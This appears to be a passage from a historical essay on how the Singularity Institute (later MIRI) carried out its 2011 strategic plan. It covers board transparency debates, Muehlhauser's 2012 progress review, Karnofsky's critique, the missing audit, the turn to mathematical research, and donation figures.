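Shulman was wary of publishing the board's minutes, though he said that the decision belonged to the board. He said that directors had to speak frankly about possible speakers, partners and employees, and that publication could hurt people and damage useful relationships. Another commenter predicted that directors would have the real discussion beforehand and leave it out of the minutes. Muehlhauser opposed publication for Shulman's reasons and because the Institute would have to either spend a lot of time explaining each decision or face waves of criticism for choices that looked arbitrary. He promised a web page on transparency, monthly progress reports and an annual report, but said that all this took time when the Institute was starting "from pretty close to 0".

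Wei Dai asked whether the directors made their arguments at the meetings. Muehlhauser said that the arguments were scattered across dozens of conversations, mostly outside the boardroom. If so, the minutes would have contained little of what Wei Dai wanted, and he was willing to drop the idea. He wanted some written account of the reasoning, so that outsiders could find errors and donors could see that the decisions were sound.

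Muehlhauser agreed in principle but doubted it was worth the effort. He expected to learn more from an hour each with Bostrom and the researcher Paul Christiano than from four hours writing up his thoughts for casual readers. Wei Dai reminded him that Yudkowsky had once put off publishing his decision theory because it would take too long to explain. When forum members did discuss the subject, they made progress, and some became research associates.

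Muehlhauser was also cautious because readers without enough background would think he sounded crazy and hold it against him. The cartoonist Scott Adams had found that one disagreeable blog post could put people off *Dilbert* even if they had liked nine others. Muehlhauser also argued that decision theory differed from strategy because people could agree on when they had a result, whereas nobody would know for years whether a strategy had been right. When another participant described how staff at the Future of Humanity Institute discussed odd ideas around a whiteboard and felt they were making progress, Muehlhauser said that this changed his attitude "a bit".

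By March 2012 he had gone further and begun a public series on Less Wrong, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), which opened with a question from Wei Dai about how to improve the chances of a good intelligence explosion. The introduction listed more than twenty strategic questions, including which problems were too dangerous to discuss and how to be sure that a Friendly AI team would be altruistic.

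The replies gave some support to both men. One commenter argued that Friendly AI was too risky and that a machine which turned the universe into lifeless paperclips might be preferable, a remark that could frighten off a newcomer. But a researcher from the Future of Humanity Institute answered the questions one by one and saw little advantage in restricting discussion of most open problems. The researcher also gave very rough figures, from memory, for some of that institute's estimates. Its staff had put the probability of each step towards disaster, such as AI arriving this century and its abilities then growing explosively, at between 20 and 80 per cent. Multiplied together, these came to roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Still, the Singularity Institute had made estimating the risk one of its research goals, and Wei Dai had asked in the earlier thread whether anyone had posted its estimates.

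The dispute continued after the Institute became MIRI. In a forum discussion in September 2013, Muehlhauser wrote that strategy meetings quickly turned to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for five years or more but that, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. He said he had tried many times to get them written, but more pay would not make either man write faster, and hiring people to interview them had mostly failed unless he did the writing himself. When a commenter asked whether this was crazy, he replied that they were "preaching to the choir". He agreed to lower his standards and post some quick, unpolished thoughts on one strategic question within a few days.

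## How much of the plan was carried out?

In July 2012, eleven months after the plan appeared, Muehlhauser reviewed its 20 goals one by one on Less Wrong. Readers had reason to treat his assessments with some care, since he and Helm had been the plan's main contributors, he now ran the Institute, and he ended the review with an appeal for donations. He did, however, freely admit several failures. The table below sorts his prose answers into groups, and its last row lists parts of goals that the Institute gave up or put off.

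| Result | Research | Outreach | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | None | Running the Summit; using Less Wrong; academic publications; ties with sympathetic communities; volunteers; donor relations | A new body for rationality training; lines of credit; a better return on reserves; advertising vacancies |
| Partly met | Clarifying open problems; recruiting researchers | Website and introductory material | Charity Navigator's guidelines; staff orientation; staff standards |
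| Not met | Solving open problems; estimating the risk | Grants; media work and Yudkowsky's books | None |
| Dropped or put off | Visits to universities and competitions | Videos and articles for other sites | Five independent board members; job descriptions |

By this count, the Institute fully met ten goals, partly met six and missed four. It fully met six of the nine outreach goals and four of the seven organisational goals, but none of the four research goals.

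### Research lagged behind

Recruitment was the most successful of the research goals. The Institute had planned to add four to eight research associates if its funding held steady, and it added about six. It also hired nearly a dozen remote researchers, a few of them full-time.

The institute did little to estimate the risk from AI. Some analysis had appeared in a paper and in the replies to Karnofsky, and Salamon was building a simple model. Muehlhauser wanted to hire someone to continue his series on AI strategy but lacked the money. The best news on solving problems in Friendly AI theory was that Vladimir Slepnev, a research associate, was writing up a result in decision theory.

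The gap between research and outreach is partly due to the plan listing academic publications under outreach. Although Muehlhauser had argued in November 2011 that journals were hardly worth the trouble, he reported more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He managed this by delegating to remote collaborators, who in May 2012 were doing 80 to 95 per cent of the work on a dozen papers in development. But MIRI later classed the papers he wrote with Helm and Salamon as expository, meaning that they explained existing ideas. They helped newcomers understand the Institute's case but did little to solve its central problem.

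### Outreach and management

Outsiders could easily check some of the outreach results, such as the new website and newsletter, but had to rely on Muehlhauser's account for others. He estimated that volunteers were doing two to five times as much work per month as in the past few years, and said that Shulman had spent dozens of hours getting to know people in optimal philanthropy, work that had been "mostly invisible".

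The plan relied on Yudkowsky's rationality books to reach technical researchers, but the books were on hold. The Institute had retained the author of a best-selling science book to try writing them that autumn. One reader was pleased that this would free Yudkowsky for other work, but another called the lack of progress on the books the one real disappointment in the review.

Muehlhauser considered the founding of CFAR perhaps the year's most impressive achievement, because dozens of smaller pieces had to work together. By July the new charity had tax-exempt status and a website, and was running well-reviewed retreats. It held five workshops in 2012, including one for entrepreneurs and one for mathematically gifted young people.

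The Institute met six of the nine Charity Navigator measures. It had put its financial returns and a list of its board members online, and published its policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, pay and privacy. It was preparing a records retention policy, and the audit had to wait until a bookkeeper had put the accounts in order. Muehlhauser had dropped the aim of having five independent board members after hearing too many "nightmare stories" about large boards.

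This was a weak reason. Five independent members hardly make a large board, and their oversight of management was worth some loss of speed at a charity that had recently suffered a large theft. Of the nine measures, the board and the audit also carried the most points in Charity Navigator's later scoring, so six out of nine makes the result look better than it was.

### Muehlhauser's verdict and the readers' replies

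Muehlhauser thought the Institute was "a bit behind" where he had hoped it would be, largely because it had put so much effort into launching CFAR. Under the plan, the Institute would hand over rationality training so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI, but in the first year the handover took time away from that work. The delay was probably worthwhile, since the Institute only had to launch CFAR once.

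Fundraising had also been hard. One donor never paid a pledge of $46,000, despite repeated reminders. Supporters were anxious to see the Institute move from building a movement to doing research, a change Muehlhauser said he had been fighting for since he became director. He had spent much of his time repairing an organisation that was "in pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived, and donors found such repairs unexciting. He warned that the Institute would not finish the job unless fundraising improved within three to six months.

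Most replies were warm. One reader thought one phase of the Institute's history had ended happily, because it had created CFAR and was still recognisably devoted to Friendly AI. Another compared the review favourably with the 2010 attempt at public goals. A donor was content to leave strategy to the Institute but wanted some research alongside the recruiting, and thought a list of open problems would be closer to research than a better website.

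Some readers also had criticisms. One asked why a group devoted to catastrophic risks had not analysed the risks to itself for the coming year, with odds, consequences and remedies. Muehlhauser had graded communication with donors a success, but another reader had not known about the July fundraising drive until reading the review, and wondered how many others had missed it.

### What happened to "Open Problems in Friendly AI"?

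According to the review, Yudkowsky's series "Open Problems in Friendly AI" was due to begin in late August. The idea was older than the plan. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog (2012), recalled that one of his first proposals as an intern, in April 2011, was a technical document with almost the same title.

In late September a reader asked whether the series on open problems was still coming. By December, according to MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), Yudkowsky had published twelve posts of an introductory series on epistemology (the theory of knowledge) as a precursor to the open problems, which were still "forthcoming".

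The first instalment came out in April 2013 as a 93-page technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which MIRI (2013) described as explaining one of its open problems. Yudkowsky had meant to write it as a series of posts, but the argument became too compact to divide. He asked how much more intelligence an AI would gain by reinvesting its existing intelligence in improving itself. If people on each side of the debate stated their views as return-on-investment curves, they could say which curves the historical evidence had already ruled out. This was close to the intelligence explosion models that the plan had called for under risk estimation.

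The second instalment, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, followed on 6 June 2013, according to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*. An AI that rewrites itself needs some reason to trust the new version, such as a proof that whatever the new version concludes is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents a consistent system from proving this in general about a successor that reasons from the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the original work on this obstacle and refined it at two research workshops.

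The second paper was the kind of technical explanation that quartz had found missing in November 2011. It was aimed at mathematicians and stated a problem they could work on without accepting the Institute's views about the future. But it came nearly two years after the plan, and two long papers were not the broad survey that recruits needed. In October 2013, Yudkowsky said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* that he still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems" as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

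### Did better management make the Institute a better bet?

Karnofsky published a long critique of the Institute in May 2012, two months before the review. A Less Wrong member reposted the part about the organisation as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky welcomed the strategic plan and the monthly updates as steps towards transparency, but he still didn't see the Institute committing to clear measures by which it could be judged. In his view, its goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers.

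The July review supports him on this. Muehlhauser could count better relations with other communities as a success because the plan did not define success.

Karnofsky had several other complaints:

- **Endorsements.** The Institute's best-known supporters, Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views on Friendly AI when he heard them speak at the Summit.
- **Rationality.** Staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, without the commercial successes or prestigious awards that would support this. He expected such overconfidence to make them too selective about whom they hired and which critics they took seriously.
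- **Activities.** Most of the staff's time seemed to go to things other than Friendly AI. He noted from the plan that Yudkowsky was busy with popular books.
- **The theft.** A loss that large relative to the budget pointed to a major failure in hiring or financial controls, and the Institute had not explained it properly in public.

He had a good impression of Muehlhauser and Helm and expected some improvement. But he thought it reasonable to judge the Institute by its record, since its leaders were so new.

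Muehlhauser conceded much of this and listed reforms made since September 2011. He now met regularly with each staff member and tracked the cost of major projects. Three or four people checked the bank accounts, and the Institute had won court judgments to recover much of the stolen money. It had also hired the philosopher Rachael Briggs to write up its decision theory for a leading philosophy journal. He claimed only that the Institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

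Yudkowsky commented that these improvements would have been impossible without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that a strategic plan, a donor database, work logs and sound bookkeeping were all in the beginner's guide *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. He added that when he phoned the Institute's advisers after his appointment, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky replied that he had been misunderstood. He said money had mattered because it kept the Institute going until it found someone who could run it, which he could not do himself.

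Ignorance of the standard advice was apparently only part of the problem, since Yudkowsky, according to another comment, had read the same guide when he founded the Institute in 2000. The Institute also hadn't been looking very hard for managers. One commenter recalled that it scored its visiting fellows on their Less Wrong votes and conference papers but gave no points for improving the organisation.

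David Gerard, who had long experience of small charities, thought all this was normal. He wrote in *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies* that charities often take years to turn from a band of enthusiasts into a professional organisation, and that everyone involved feels stupid afterwards. He had watched it happen at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and at a music industry association in Western Australia. He thought generous supporters can keep an incompetent charity going for a long time, as Thiel and other rich fans had done for the Institute.

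Even if the institute had completed every reform, the harder question of whether it could produce important new technical work would have remained. One commenter said that a book can teach anyone to keep proper accounts but not to produce such work, and compared the difference to that between assembling a robot from a kit and designing a groundbreaking new one. Most organisations that learn to keep proper accounts never produce important technical work.

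Another reader argued from the earlier failures that if the Institute had ignored well-understood methods of running a charity, it might also be ignoring basics when it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This is suggestive, though people who neglect bookkeeping can still be careful about mathematics. The first commenter's point is stronger. The reforms removed a reason to distrust the Institute with money, but a donor who doubted its research still needed to see that research improve.

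### The missing audit

The audit was the clearest case of a basic reform left undone. In July 2012 a Less Wrong reader told a friend studying accounting about the theft, and the friend immediately asked whether an outside accountant audited the Institute's statements. They found no sign of an audit, and the friend said he would never give to a charity without one.

Muehlhauser replied that an outside accountant already prepared the Institute's tax returns, but an audit would have to wait until a bookkeeper, for whom he was interviewing candidates, had cleaned up the accounts. He said these services cost money and that he believed many charities of the same size went without them. Yudkowsky added that charities normally began to have audits when donations reached $2 million a year, and that the Institute had recently passed an examination by the tax authority.

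One critic was unimpressed, saying that his girlfriend's family ran a smaller company and kept its books in order. Others suggested asking a large accounting firm to do the work for free. Muehlhauser was looking into this, but ranked it about 27th on his "urgent to-do list". One reader found that Deloitte ran such a programme but accepted applications only through its own staff, and another offered to use his contacts there.

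Muehlhauser also invited worried donors to earmark gifts for the bookkeeper and the audit. The offer was reasonable, but it meant donors would have to pay for the evidence they wanted to see before they gave. An audit may well have been unusual for a charity of this size, but the Institute had made it a goal, and after a theft it needed one more than most charities did.

### The turn to research

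By December 2012 the Institute was telling donors it had achieved "most of the goals" in the plan. Singularity University, a Silicon Valley company that taught courses on new technology, had bought the Singularity Summit, and the Institute had agreed to change its name as part of the deal. The Institute, renamed MIRI, put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers. The plan had named the Summit as one of four priorities, so the sale was a change of direction. It also settled a reader's question from August 2011 about why an institute concentrating on research should keep a conference.

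In its 2013 strategy, published that April, MIRI wrote that the plan's short-term goals "were largely accomplished". This is fair if "short-term" excludes grants and solving open problems, which Muehlhauser said he had always meant for later. Of the other 18 goals, the Institute had met ten and partly met six by July 2012. But MIRI's description leaves out the risk estimates and the books.

MIRI now intended to do much less public outreach. It was unsure that more outreach would achieve much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige MIRI could not match, had begun doing outreach too. In its research, MIRI chose mathematics over strategy and philosophy. Few people knew enough to do useful strategic research, and much of the existing analysis had never been written down, as Wei Dai had complained. Mathematicians, by contrast, could quickly understand a well-stated problem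 and enjoy working on it even if they did not care about AI risk.

Four people attended the first research workshop in November 2012, and their work led to a new probabilistic logic that partly avoids a classic limit on how far a formal language can describe its own truth. When MIRI posted a draft of a recent result, Timothy Gowers, whose Polymath Project Muehlhauser had admired, commented within hours. Further workshops would cost about $5,000 each, so MIRI preferred them to hiring until it knew what worked.

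In the October 2013 conversation, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt questioned this choice, doubting that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Muehlhauser said that groups such as CFAR and the Future of Humanity Institute had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work. He also said that MIRI was trying out grant applications, a goal it had postponed in 2012.

### Did the extra money arrive?

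The plan's more ambitious list of activities depended on fundraising growing by $500,000 and staying there. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives these figures from the Form 990s:

| Year | Donations | Programme income | Sales of assets | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | $0 | $946,356 |
| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,633,946 |
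| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $1,722,383 |

Total revenue rose by more than $500,000 in 2012, but donations are the better measure because much of the increase came from selling assets, probably including the Summit. Donations were about $342,000 above their 2011 level in 2012 and $665,000 above it in 2013, so MIRI passed the target two years after the plan. They were still more than $500,000 above the 2011 level in 2014.

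The sale also reduced MIRI's programme income, which had presumably come mostly from the Summit and almost disappeared in 2013. Leaving out asset sales, MIRI's revenue that year was only about $410,000 higher than in 2011. Its spending fell by nearly half, from $1.3 million to $702,000, so it had larger reserves and a smaller operation.

Some activities on the longer list began before the money had been raised. The Institute hired two researchers in 2012 and held its first research workshop that November. CFAR ran a programme for mathematically gifted young people that was much like the planned summer school. MIRI's strategy for 2013 included more workshops and visiting fellows, but no large prizes or sabbatical places for professors.

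MIRI later marked the 2011 plan "now obsolete" on its website and directed readers to its 2013 priorities, which it had introduced as less than a detailed strategic plan. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, donations once funded research papers on AI alignment and have more recently funded a technical governance team and a book with a launch campaign. The newer work is closer to the public outreach that MIRI reduced in 2013.
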